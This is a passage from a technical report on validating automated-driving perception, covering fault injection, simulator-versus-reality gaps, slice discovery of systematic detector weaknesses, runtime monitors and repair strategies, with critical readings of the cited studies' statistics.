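| second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
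| highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The first change will rarely affect a network, while the last can dominate all later calculations. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in the accuracy of image-recognition networks mainly to one or a few flipped exponent bits, even though its experiments excluded the highest exponent bit.

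Testing every bit is impractical. A network with 10 million weights of 16 bits each has 160 million bits, and each would need a run over many images. PyTorchALFI therefore draws a random sample of faults before the test starts. The number of faults is

n = images × passes through the images × faults per image

so 1,000 images, five passes and one fault per image require 5,000 faults. For each fault, the tool stores the layer, the position within the layer and the bit. It can select layers in proportion to their size, so that every weight has the same chance. Engineers can reload the stored list later and expose a modified network to exactly the same faults. Otherwise, a better result might only mean that the second sample was milder.

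The tool runs the intact and the faulty network on the same image, and there are three possible outcomes:

- The fault is harmless if the output stays the same. Networks have a good deal of redundancy, so this is common.
- The fault is visible if the calculation produces infinity or "not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. A simple check can catch this, and the system can discard the frame.
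- The fault causes silent corruption if the output looks normal but is wrong, for example because a pedestrian has disappeared from the object list.

Comparing the faulty network's output with the intact network's, as well as with ground truth, separates errors caused by the hardware fault from those the detector makes anyway. Engineers still have to decide which differences matter, since a bounding box that moves by a millimetre is harmless. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) defines a hazard as a change that leads to a potentially unsafe decision by whoever uses the detector's output. It counts the affected images and reports separate rates for silent corruption and visible errors.

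Gräfe and colleagues report that the detector RetinaNet, trained on the COCO collection of everyday photographs, produced incorrect detections in 4.2 per cent of cases with one faulty weight per image. Visible errors, in the form of infinity or "not a number" values, occurred in less than 1 per cent, so checking for those values would catch fewer than one in five of the harmful faults. The image classifier VGG-16 was more sensitive, with silent errors in 11.8 per cent of cases, but that experiment flipped only exponent bits. If flips in the other 24 bits were always harmless, the rate for a randomly chosen bit would be about 3 per cent. Error rates from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both selected from the same bit positions.

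These percentages apply once a fault has occurred. To estimate the risk on the road, engineers have to multiply them by the hardware's fault rate and consider how long a fault lasts. A wrong activation affects one frame, and a tracker can usually fill in a detection missed in that frame. A wrong weight stays in memory until the software reloads it, so it can make the detector miss the same pedestrian in frame after frame. PyTorchALFI lets engineers keep a weight fault for one image, a batch or the whole test set, and only the longer settings reveal these repeated misses.

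Real hardware also fails in more complicated ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Most of the results with flipped bits had more than one. Other faults set values to zero, and the damage often recurred at regular intervals across the output because the processor handles values in fixed groups. A test that flips one bit at a time may therefore underestimate the damage. PyTorchALFI can inject several faults at once or insert random values, but faults at random positions do not reproduce the regular pattern.

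Some researchers also use "fault injection" to mean altering the camera image. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a set of 350,751 altered images for testing detectors on small onboard computers, with faults such as lens distortion, motion blur and fog. A detector that handles these poor inputs well may still do badly when bit flips corrupt the network's calculations, or the reverse.

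### From errors on recordings to failures on the road

After provoking errors, engineers need to know which ones would affect the vehicle. An offline test runs the component on recordings, so its output doesn't affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the output controls the car, and the next image depends on what the car did.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) measured how well offline results predict closed-loop driving. They tested 82 versions of a driving model that plans a path directly from camera images and, in some versions, lidar data. Each version drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 kilometres in length. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations. The table shows how strongly each offline measure correlates with the driving score.

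| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| share of frames with the wrong steering category (left, straight or right) | 0.22 |
| share of frames with a steering error above a limit that grows with the correct angle | 0.56 |
| best earlier measure in the comparison | 0.61 |
| errors weighted by the model's uncertainty | 0.69 |

With a correlation of 0.22, the offline measure accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in driving scores. Aich and colleagues give several reasons for the weak correlation. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the few frames that matter hardly affect the average. The same deviation can also be safe or disastrous, depending on whether a vehicle is in the next lane. And in a closed loop, a small error puts the car in a slightly different place, where it may make a larger one.

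The last measure in the table is their own. They run the model several times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, and give more weight to errors on images where the predictions vary widely. This weighting raised the correlation, but they also tuned how the measure combines different errors, so its lead may shrink on other models.

These models plan a path, so the result may not apply to object detectors. In their emergency-braking simulation, Liao and colleagues found a closer link between detectors' benchmark scores and collision rates, perhaps because an emergency brake uses a detector's output in a very simple way.

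Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, studied detectors in more complex driving, using systems in which the car combines its own sensor data with data from roadside units. They first drove each CARLA route with perfect perception and kept only the routes that the car completed without a violation, so any later failure must involve perception. The detector's average precision was 15.4 per cent lower in runs that ended in a violation than in the others.

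Guo and colleagues also counted six types of perception error in the last ten seconds of each run to see which made a violation more likely. Under normal conditions, the only type with a statistically significant effect was misplaced boxes that the roadside data had failed to correct, and each additional one raised the odds of a violation by 1.9 per cent. Even this evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.047, and if the tests were independent and none of the six types mattered, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Bad perception clearly accompanied bad driving in these runs, but counting errors by type does not identify which errors caused the violations.

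### When the simulator and the real car disagree

A closed-loop test in a simulator can still give a different result from the same test in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated this with a small model car that had a camera and a depth sensor. They built indoor tracks with obstacles, modelled them in a simulator, and ran matching tests in four ways:

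- in the simulator alone
- with the real car moving on the track, but receiving simulated sensor data
- in mixed reality, where the real car receives its own sensor data with virtual objects added
- entirely in the real world

One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed. The other was a modular system that grouped the points from the depth sensor into obstacles, without any learning, and then planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

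| System and track | Simulator alone | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera network, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| camera network, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| modular system, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
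| modular system, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Failures occurred in three of the six rows, each time only in the simulator or only in the real world. On the bend, the camera network failed only in the simulator, and the modular system failed only in the real world. In the unfamiliar room, the camera network failed only in the real world, probably because the simulator's images did not reproduce the new surroundings. The numbers of runs are small, but the camera network's results on the bend, five failures out of five in the simulator and none in the real world, are hard to attribute to chance.

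To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, so perception had caused the failures. The parking platform may hide such failures because its path planner also receives true positions.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. At the same throttle setting, it travelled about 30 per cent too far, and its braking distance was about 12 per cent too short. These errors in motion contributed less to the differences in behaviour than perception did. Using a real car with simulated sensors removed most of them, but the test results were still unreliable. Mixed reality matched the real results in every row, but it needs a real vehicle, a track and precise position tracking. A team could use it for the few dozen most important scenes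 from a search, but not for thousands.

### Matching outputs from different evidence

A detector may give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy for different reasons. It might detect a pedestrian by her outline in the real image and by an unnaturally sharp shadow in the simulated one. The outputs would then no longer match in a scene where the shadow falls differently.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model whose outputs match on real and generated scenes also relies on matching evidence in both. They trained ten versions of an image generator to produce counterparts to 96 real driving scenes. They then ran three already trained models, unchanged, on both versions of each scene. One model predicts the steering angle, one marks the area where the car can drive,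 and one marks lane lines.

For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of the evidence the model relies on. The distance between the maps for the real and synthetic images measures how much that evidence differs. If similar outputs meant similar evidence, agreement between outputs would have a strong negative correlation with this distance. The correlation was weak for all three models, at −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, which also had the wrong sign.

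Safaei and colleagues checked that their measure of evidence could detect a known difference, because a useless measure would also correlate weakly with everything. They added a small patch to the images and trained one copy of the steering model to read the angle from the patch's brightness, and a second copy to keep using the road. On 60 test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original model's output. But the first copy's evidence map concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and was 2.1 times as far from the original's map as the second copy's was.

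This control supports the measure for steering, but a similar test did not work for the other two models. The maps also depend on how they are made. When Safaei and colleagues used a second method, the two measures of distance agreed closely for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). Some of the weak correlation with outputs may therefore be noise. The outputs often matched poorly too, with average agreement of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.12 on scales that end at 1. The study gives good reason to doubt that matching outputs are enough, but it can't show how often closely matching outputs rest on different evidence.

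Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large difference in evidence as a reason to question or reject a simulated result, but not treating a small difference as proof that the result is valid. The check is fast enough for routine use, since the whole comparison took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Before trusting a simulated failure or a simulated pass

When a search reports a collision, the engineer should first ask whether any detector could have prevented it. The parking car needs about 2 metres to stop from its top speed, including the delay before it brakes. If a pedestrian steps out one metre ahead of it at that speed, the collision is not evidence of a perception fault. The engineer can check by rerunning the scene with true positions in place of the detector's list, as in Guo and colleagues' choice of routes. If the car still collides, something other than perception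 caused the collision.

If the collision disappears, the detector was at fault, but the rendering may have caused its error. The engineer can check by slightly varying the lighting, textures and clothing. A failure that occurs with only one texture is probably an artefact. If the failure persists, it is worth looking for similar scenes in real recordings or staging a few in a real car park with a dummy. Investigating a failure that does not recur in reality wastes some time, but retraining the detector on it could do more harm by adapting the detector to a flaw in the simulator.

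A simulated pass needs stricter checks, because nobody will investigate a hazard that the test failed to reveal. One check is to delete the pedestrian from the detector's list of objects and run the scene again. If the car still avoids her, perhaps because the planner receives her true position from the simulator, the test did not depend on perception, so the pass is not evidence that the detector works. The engineer should also confirm that the simulated braking distance is not shorter than the real one.

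The most informative check uses failures that the team already knows from reality. For example, engineers could take 40 real recordings in which the detector missed a pedestrian and rebuild the scenes in the simulator. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 36 of the rebuilt scenes, a pass in a similar simulated scene is some evidence that it would also detect the pedestrian in reality. If it misses the pedestrian in only 12, the simulator fails to reproduce most of the failures of this kind, and even thousands of passes would not compensate for that. The team should separately measure the share of simulated misses that recur in real images, because a single agreement rate, such as the 89 per cent for ISU-Test, combines both measures with all the easy successes.

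## Finding the conditions under which errors cluster

A few months of monitoring and searching can leave a team with several hundred confirmed misses, each in its own frame. Engineers cannot fix these misses one at a time, and a list of frames does not show what to record next. They can act on a statement such as "the detector misses 18 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothing at night, compared with 5 per cent of all pedestrians". It describes a group that people can recognise in new recordings, and anyone can test it on fresh data.

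A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices in which a component makes many more errors than average. A high error rate alone does not make a subset informative. The set of all missed pedestrians has an error rate of 100 per cent, but engineers learn nothing new from it unless its members share some other describable property.

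### Attributes first, then a search

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from properties that a safety expert might take from the ODD. For pedestrians in traffic, these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and occlusion. The method has four steps:

1. Cut each pedestrian out of the image and let CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, choose the attribute that fits best, such as dark or bright clothing.
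2. Run the component and record which pedestrians it misses.
3. Search all single attributes and all pairs for high error rates, using an algorithm called SliceLine. Nine properties with two values each give 18 single attributes and 144 pairs, or 162 slices.
4. Correct the error rates for attributes that CLIP got wrong, and search again.

SliceLine ranks slices by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small size:

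score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (objects outside the slice / objects inside it)

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of 10,000 pedestrians. A slice of 1,000 pedestrians with an error rate of 15 per cent scores 1.45. A slice of 200 with an error rate of 25 per cent scores 1.35, so the larger slice ranks higher despite its lower error rate.

The correction is necessary because CLIP is often wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 pedestrians per attribute by hand. On BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images, 76 per cent of the pedestrians that CLIP labelled as darkly dressed really were, and 81 per cent of those it labelled as brightly dressed. The corrected error rate is

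(e₁q₂ − e₂(1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₂ − 1)

where e₁ and e₂ are the observed error rates in the labelled slice and in the rest, and q₁ and q₂ are the shares of correct labels in each. If the detector misses 10 per cent of the "dark" group and 4 per cent of the "bright" one, the corrected rates are 12.5 and 2 per cent. Wrong labels mix the two groups and make them look more alike, and the formula undoes the mixing.

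The method assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on whether CLIP was right. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. This is plausible because a half-hidden person in poor light may cause errors in both networks. When CLIP's labels are close to random, the denominator approaches zero and the method discards the slice.

### Hats, dark clothing and an impossible error rate

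To test the method against correct attributes, Gannamaneni and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 portraits with attribute labels. An image classifier correctly recognised that the picture showed a person in 94.4 per cent of cases. The worst slices all involved hats, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object. Among women in hats, the raw error rate was 38 per cent, the corrected rate was 61 per cent and the true rate was 69 per cent. The correction can also overshoot. Among people with hats and no beard, it raised the error rate from 33 to 69 per cent, when the true rate was 51 per cent. Even so, the seven slices that the method ranked worst included the six that were actually worst.

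They then examined three models on pedestrians in road and railway images. The table gives two of the top five slices for each model. The averages are calculated from the published gaps.

| Dataset | Slice | Pedestrians | Corrected error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| BDD100K | not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| Cityscapes | adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% | 1.5% |
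| Cityscapes | dark skin | 997 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19 | young | 541 | 86.6% | 64.4% |
| RailSem19 | young, dark skin | 173 | 100% | 64.4% |

These results do not cover small pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed them because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably, and because size would have dominated the search.

The dark-clothing slice comes close to the kind of statement engineers need, but its error rate is unreliable. All five top slices on BDD100K include "not blurry", and only 48 per cent of the pedestrians with that label were labelled correctly. For "blurry" the share was 71 per cent, so the correction's denominator is 0.19, which multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five. The published figures imply that the raw miss rates were probably around 7 per cent for "not blurry" and 5 per cent for "blurry", which the correction changed to about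 13 and 2 per cent. Without the correction, "not blurry" would have fallen short of the study's cut-off of 1.5 times the average. With only 60 hand checks per attribute, the correct multiplier could easily be between four and ten. It would also be odd for a detector to miss sharp pedestrians more often than blurred ones.

The last row of the table has a similar problem. The published gap between that slice and the average is 46 percentage points, which implies a corrected error rate of 110 per cent. The rate was apparently capped at 100. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for deciding what to inspect, but people should relabel a few hundred of the pedestrians in that slice before a team pays for new recordings.

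### Slices that people have to name

Other methods, such as DOMINO and Spotlight, don't need a prepared list of conditions. They group images by their errors and by a network's internal features. These groups can reveal a weakness nobody thought of, but someone has to work out what the images in each group have in common. On CelebA, DOMINO's first group contained 64 per cent of the classifier's errors and came with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person".

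*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people name such groups correctly. The researchers showed 15 participants 40 slices from DOMINO and a similar tool, PLANESPOT, and asked them to describe where an object detection model does badly. They collected up to 40 images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. Participants were right more often with these slices than with a random selection of errors. But the number of images in a slice that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same slice differently. Twenty missed stop signs in snow may suggest that a detector fails in snow, even if it finds most other stop signs in snow. Engineers therefore need to test a description on images that match it, including those the detector got right.

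Attribute pairs also cannot express relations between objects. For example, the pair "bicycle" and "occluded" does not specify what hides the bicycle. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a phrase, and the method keeps the phrase if errors become more frequent as the score rises. On a benchmark with 21 kinds of detection failure defined by experts, 74 per cent of GH-ESD's 102 phrases matched a real failure, and together they covered 90 per cent of the kinds. HiBug2, which combines attributes, produced 3,666 slices, of which 36 per cent matched, and covered 71 per cent of the kinds. The comparison favours GH-ESD somewhat, because the model that judged the matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written GH-ESD's phrases. The benchmark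 is also easier than practice, because Zhang and colleagues deleted every error outside the 21 kinds.

### Ten clouds of driving conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, by Aniket Salvi, Gereon Weiss and Mario Trapp, describes whole images instead of individual objects, and uses the resulting groups of images to decide where a car may drive. The detector is a pretrained YOLOv5, and the images come from BDD100K. Each image has eight properties: weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and yes-or-no entries for blur and low contrast. Each also has a label showing whether the detector missed an object. The researchers used 6,127 images for learning and 2,626 for testing.

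The learning algorithm takes one image at a time. An image that resembles an existing group joins it and shifts the group's average, while any other image starts a new group. The algorithm also merges or deletes groups that contribute little to its predictions. Salvi and colleagues call the groups data clouds because they have no sharp edge. An image at distance d from the centre of a cloud with spread σ has the membership

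1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

which is 1 at the centre and 0.5 at a distance of σ. Each cloud has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something.

The algorithm found ten clouds, and detection is predicted to be reliable in eight of them. The other two cover very dark images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues exclude both from the ODD, one of several possible repairs, and write the narrowed ODD in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs. About 87 per cent of the test images fell inside the narrowed ODD.

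The exclusions are easy to read, but a car would have difficulty applying them because it needs a range for each property and they give only a single value, such as a brightness of 18.167, taken from the cloud's centre. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one example may represent a cloud poorly. The ODD's list of permitted weather also leaves out rain and fog.

### From missed cars to crashes

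Salvi and colleagues next use a safety-argument template from Salay and colleagues to estimate how often the remaining misses would cause a crash with a stopped car ahead.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| hazardous misses per frame | 0.232 | measured in the eight remaining clouds |
| stopped cars per frame | 0.0022 | one every 500 metres, at 40 km/h and ten frames per second |
| crashes per hazardous miss | 1 | assumed |
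| crashes per frame | 0.00051 | product of the three |

At that speed and frame rate, this seemingly small result means a crash about every 2.2 kilometres. Salvi and colleagues do not specify an acceptable limit and leave the comparison to a safety expert.

The calculation assumes, as a precaution, that every hazardous miss causes a crash, although a crash in the example takes 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of such a run would be 0.232¹⁴, or about one in a billion. If the detector either detects a given car every time or misses it every time, the probability stays at 0.232. Separate images cannot show which case is closer to the truth, so the calculation would need video.

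The calculation also counts each stopped car in only one frame, which lowers the estimate. An approaching vehicle would have the car in view for about 45 frames over the last 50 metres. If a single miss caused a crash, hardly any approach would end safely, and there would be a crash nearly every 500 metres. The figure of 0.00051 is therefore not an upper bound, even though one of its factors is as pessimistic as possible.

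It is also unclear how many of the misses are hazardous. In a later test in the same paper, only about 0.5 per cent of frames contained a miss that would lead to a collision with a stopped car. At that rate, the calculation gives one crash in about 100 kilometres. The eight clouds with a "reliable" prediction still have a hazardous miss in almost every fourth frame, and because the paper does not report the miss rate in the two excluded clouds, readers cannot tell how much the exclusions improved safety.

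### The clouds as a runtime monitor

The same rules can serve as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever they predict a miss. Salvi and colleagues compared this monitor with three common classifiers and with random alarms, using the test images inside the ODD. The last column is calculated from the safety gain (errors caught) and the availability cost (correct outputs rejected).

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct alarms |
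|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.2357 | 46% |
| naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.2082 | 47% |
| decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.2064 | 48% |
| neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.0497 | 40% |
| fuzzy monitor | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than existing monitors while maintaining availability. The table supports only the claim about availability, since even random alarms had more than ten times the fuzzy monitor's safety gain.

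Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the restricted ODD, since a detector that runs only where it is reliable leaves a monitor few errors to catch. But the residual hazard of 0.3968 means that the monitor missed an error in about 40 per cent of the images, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

Its alarms are still somewhat better than chance. The figures correspond to about 73 alarms in 2,285 images, 40 of them correct, while 73 random alarms would have been correct about 30 times. An engineer could use them to pick a few images worth inspecting, but not to find most of the detector's misses.

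### Slices too small to judge

If a detector misses 4 of 20 pedestrians on exit ramps, the observed error rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. With 80 misses among 400 pedestrians, the range narrows to between 16 and 24 per cent.

Rare conditions usually have fewer examples than that. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and found two night frames and three with glare. At that rate, collecting 300 night frames would take about 150,000 randomly chosen ones. Hüger's rule is to report the measured result and, next to it, list the risky slices that have too little data to support a conclusion.

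Hüger also proposes choosing slices in advance by risk and filling the test set with frames from them. In a selection of 200 frames, the share with a missed pedestrian in a risky condition was 98.5 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent under random selection. Most of that increase follows from how the measure is defined, because only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to any risk slice, which limits the expected share under random selection to about 37 per cent. The small detector in the test also missed over 95 per cent of the pedestrians in the random selection, so almost any crowded frame would have counted as a failure. Selecting by risk also could not make up for missing data, and the test set still contained only the two available night frames.

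### Many slices, some bad by chance

A search over many slices will find some with high error rates even if the detector has no particular weakness. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians under all conditions, and an engineer examines 162 slices of 100 pedestrians each. A slice should contain five misses on average, and the chance of ten or more is 2.8 per cent. The engineer can therefore expect four or five slices with at least double the average error rate, and ranking the slices by error rate will put these at the top.

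The engineer can keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent by requiring each slice to have a p-value below 0.05/162, or about 0.0003, which takes at least 15 misses out of 100. But this stricter threshold also hides real problems, because a slice whose true error rate is 10 per cent would reach 15 misses only about 7 per cent of the time.

Searching on one half of the data and testing on the other retains more statistical power. If the search proposes five slices, the test threshold is 0.05/5, or 0.01. With 100 new pedestrians per slice, 12 misses are enough to pass the test, and the slice with a true miss rate of 10 per cent now passes about 30 per cent of the time. *SubROC* (2025) uses such a split for tabular data. It compares each proposed slice with 1,000 random subsets of the same size, then corrects for the number of slices tested. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026),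 which deals with language models, also allows any slice discovery method to propose candidates, as long as they are validated separately. For driving data, the two halves must again come from different drives.

An error budget lets engineers keep testing slices without fixing a list of tests beforehand. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), each test uses part of the budget, and each slice that proves significant adds to it.

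### Missing attributes and false causes

A search over attributes cannot find a property that nobody listed. Gannamaneni and colleagues did not include time of day among their attributes for pedestrians, so their search could not have shown whether errors cluster at night, although BDD100K contains many night scenes. Hüger had to drop pedestrian crossings as an attribute because simple image measurements could not identify them reliably. A team can look for such gaps by inspecting a random sample of the errors that lie outside every weak slice. If many of these errors share a property, that property belongs on the list.

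If an attribute is missing, analysts can also attribute errors to the wrong one. In the invented example below, the detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians at night and 5 per cent by day, whatever the pedestrians wear.

| Clothing | Missed at night | Missed by day | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark | 160 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 17% |
| bright | 40 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 8% |

A search that leaves out time of day would show that the model performs poorly on people in dark clothing. The team might then collect daytime images of people in dark coats, which would not help.

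Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, checked for this with matched comparisons. They used 24,424 pedestrians from the CARLA simulator and a network that marks each pedestrian's pixels. Two of the simulator's human figures, numbers 9 and 23, had a low average IoU. To compare two figures, the researchers matched pedestrians of one with pedestrians of the other that were similar in distance, visibility, size and position in the image.

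Figure 9's average IoU was 0.163 lower than that of figure 4, one of the best figures, before matching, but only 0.009 lower afterwards. Figure 9 seems to have appeared mostly in difficult positions, so more training images of it would probably not help. For figure 23, the gap grew from 0.183 to 0.222 after matching, so the figure itself is a likely cause of its lower IoU.

Matching can also remove a real effect. If figure 9 were a child, its small size would be part of why it is hard to recognise, and matching by size would hide that. The study also left out pedestrians the network missed completely, so it explains poor outlines better than missed people.

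In a simulator, engineers can test a suspected cause more directly by changing one property and rendering the same scene again. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila consider this too resource-intensive for a large number of data points, but a few dozen scenes are enough to check one suspected cause. For example, the team can render the same pedestrian in a dark coat and in a bright coat, each by day and at night. If the dark coat causes extra misses only at night, the description of the weakness has to include both conditions.

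## Turning findings into design changes

Once a team knows that its detector misses pedestrians in dark coats at night, it still has to decide what to change. More images of dark coats may help, but the labels, the simulator, the requirement or the monitor could also be at fault, and each needs a different repair.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

Engineers first try to reproduce the failure. If it was recorded, they run the same software version on the saved frames. If the failure does not recur, the cause may be a dropped frame, a delay or a hardware fault, which retraining would not fix.

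Simulated failures are harder to reproduce because the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially unstable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes for a mobile robot: the physics engine, floating-point calculations, event scheduling and the neural network's varying run time.

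Engineers therefore need repeated runs before and after a repair. If a collision occurs in 30 per cent of identical runs before the repair, five passes in a row afterwards prove little, since an unrepaired system would achieve them 17 per cent of the time. With nine passes, that chance falls to 4 per cent. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which is to search for failures that occur in two simulators, because these failures are expected to be more reliable.

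When the failure recurs, a few checks narrow down the cause.

| What the engineers find | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| the detector's box fits the person, but the label is missing or misplaced | label |
| the detector misses her in the rendered scene but finds her in real images of it | simulator |
| the detector's output meets the requirement, and the car still hits her | requirement, or another module |
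| the output is right, and the alarm rests on an assumption that does not hold in this scene | monitor |
| she is clearly visible and correctly labelled, and the detector misses her | detector |

The team then estimates the severity of each weakness so that it can repair the most dangerous one first. Suppose 100,000 encounters with pedestrians in ordinary parking include 4,000 with people in dark coats at night, and the detector makes a hazardous error in 1 per cent of these, or 40 encounters. On exit ramps at dusk the rate is 6 per cent, but there are only 500 encounters, so the detector makes 30 hazardous errors. It may also miss thousands of pedestrians more than 30 metres away without any effect on the parking car. The team would therefore repair the dark-coat weakness first, then the exit-ramp weakness, and the distant misses last, even though they are the most numerous.

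The team has to count encounters on ordinary drives, because a search deliberately produces rare scenes. For a condition with few examples, the team can use the highest plausible error rate to avoid mistaking missing data for safety.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | Example in the car park |
|---|---|---|
| new data | the object is visible, and the training data contain few like it | dogs, or headlights reflected in wet concrete |
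| corrected labels | the detector repeats a mistake that the labellers made | cyclists labelled as pedestrians |
| changed loss | the detector finds the object, but its errors lean in a dangerous direction | boxes that leave the near end of a parked car uncovered |
| another sensor | the camera image does not contain the information | a person in a completely dark corner |
| revised requirement | a detector that meets the requirement would still allow harm, or the requirement demands more than safety needs | a D_safety calculated for stronger brakes |
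| narrower ODD | the condition is rare, somebody can recognise it in operation, and other repairs would cost too much | no service on open ramps in low sun |
| runtime monitor | errors remain, but the car can notice them in time and stop safely | slowing down when a depth map shows an obstacle that the detector does not report |

Some errors can be fixed without retraining. *DIALER* (2026) leaves the detector unchanged and corrects only the classes assigned to detected objects, for example when a truck is labelled as a car. Average precision for four rare vehicle classes rose from 42.4 to 49.2 per cent. Because the boxes stay the same, this repair can't move a misplaced box, recover a missed pedestrian or cause new misses.

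A runtime monitor does not improve the detector either. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and reject an image when the two diverge. On everyday photographs, this raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent. The share rose because the monitor removed images in which the detector missed many people, not because the detector found more. A car has to slow down or stop for each rejected image, so this approach suits a parking car better than one on a motorway.

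### The parking system's repair loops

Esen and Liao describe three ways findings change the parking system. In their main example, the detector misses animals that FuzzOD flags. The training data contained no animals, so the team collects images with animals and retrains the detector. Esen and Liao expect the detector in the next version of the product to recognise animals.

New data may not be enough here. The safety goal and the detector requirement UC-AVP-01 mention only pedestrians, so a detector that misses every dog can still satisfy both. UC-AVP-05 also requires full braking only for a detected pedestrian. The team would first have to decide which animals the car must stop for, then extend the requirements, the detector's classes and the braking rule. Otherwise the car could still drive into a dog that the retrained detector reports correctly.

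The shortest loop involves only the requirements. A software tool finds gaps and contradictions in them, and engineers correct these without running a simulation.

The third loop starts from simulation traces, the recorded positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and everyone around it. Specification mining looks for conditions that the traces have in common, and engineers use these to revise the requirements and the ODD. Esen and Liao name HyTeM as a tool for this but give no example of a condition it found.

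Suppose the traces show that in every remaining collision, a pedestrian steps out about one metre ahead of the car while it is moving at top speed, too close for any detector to prevent the collision. At 1.5 m/s the car would stop in about 0.9 metres, even with a half-second delay before braking. The useful fix is therefore a lower speed limit beside parked vans and pillars.

Mined conditions describe what the system did, which may differ from what it should do. If the detector always finds pedestrians late, late braking will appear in every trace, and the mined conditions may include it as normal behaviour. An engineer has to compare each condition with the safety goal before adopting it.

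Esen and Liao describe how the loops connect but report no measurements from before and after any of these repairs, so evidence that such repairs work has to come from other studies.

### Retraining on frames that break a rule

Kang and colleagues provided early evidence in 2020, when they used their model assertions to choose training data. Their selection algorithm, BAL, works in rounds:

1. In the first round, it picks frames at random from those that the rules flagged. People label them, and the team retrains the detector.
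2. It counts how far each rule's alarms have fallen since the previous round.
3. It takes more frames from the rules whose alarms fell most, and favours frames with high severity scores.
4. It spreads a quarter of the labelling budget evenly over all rules, so that it does not neglect any.
5. If no rule's alarms fall by at least 1 per cent, it returns to random selection or to frames on which the detector has low confidence.

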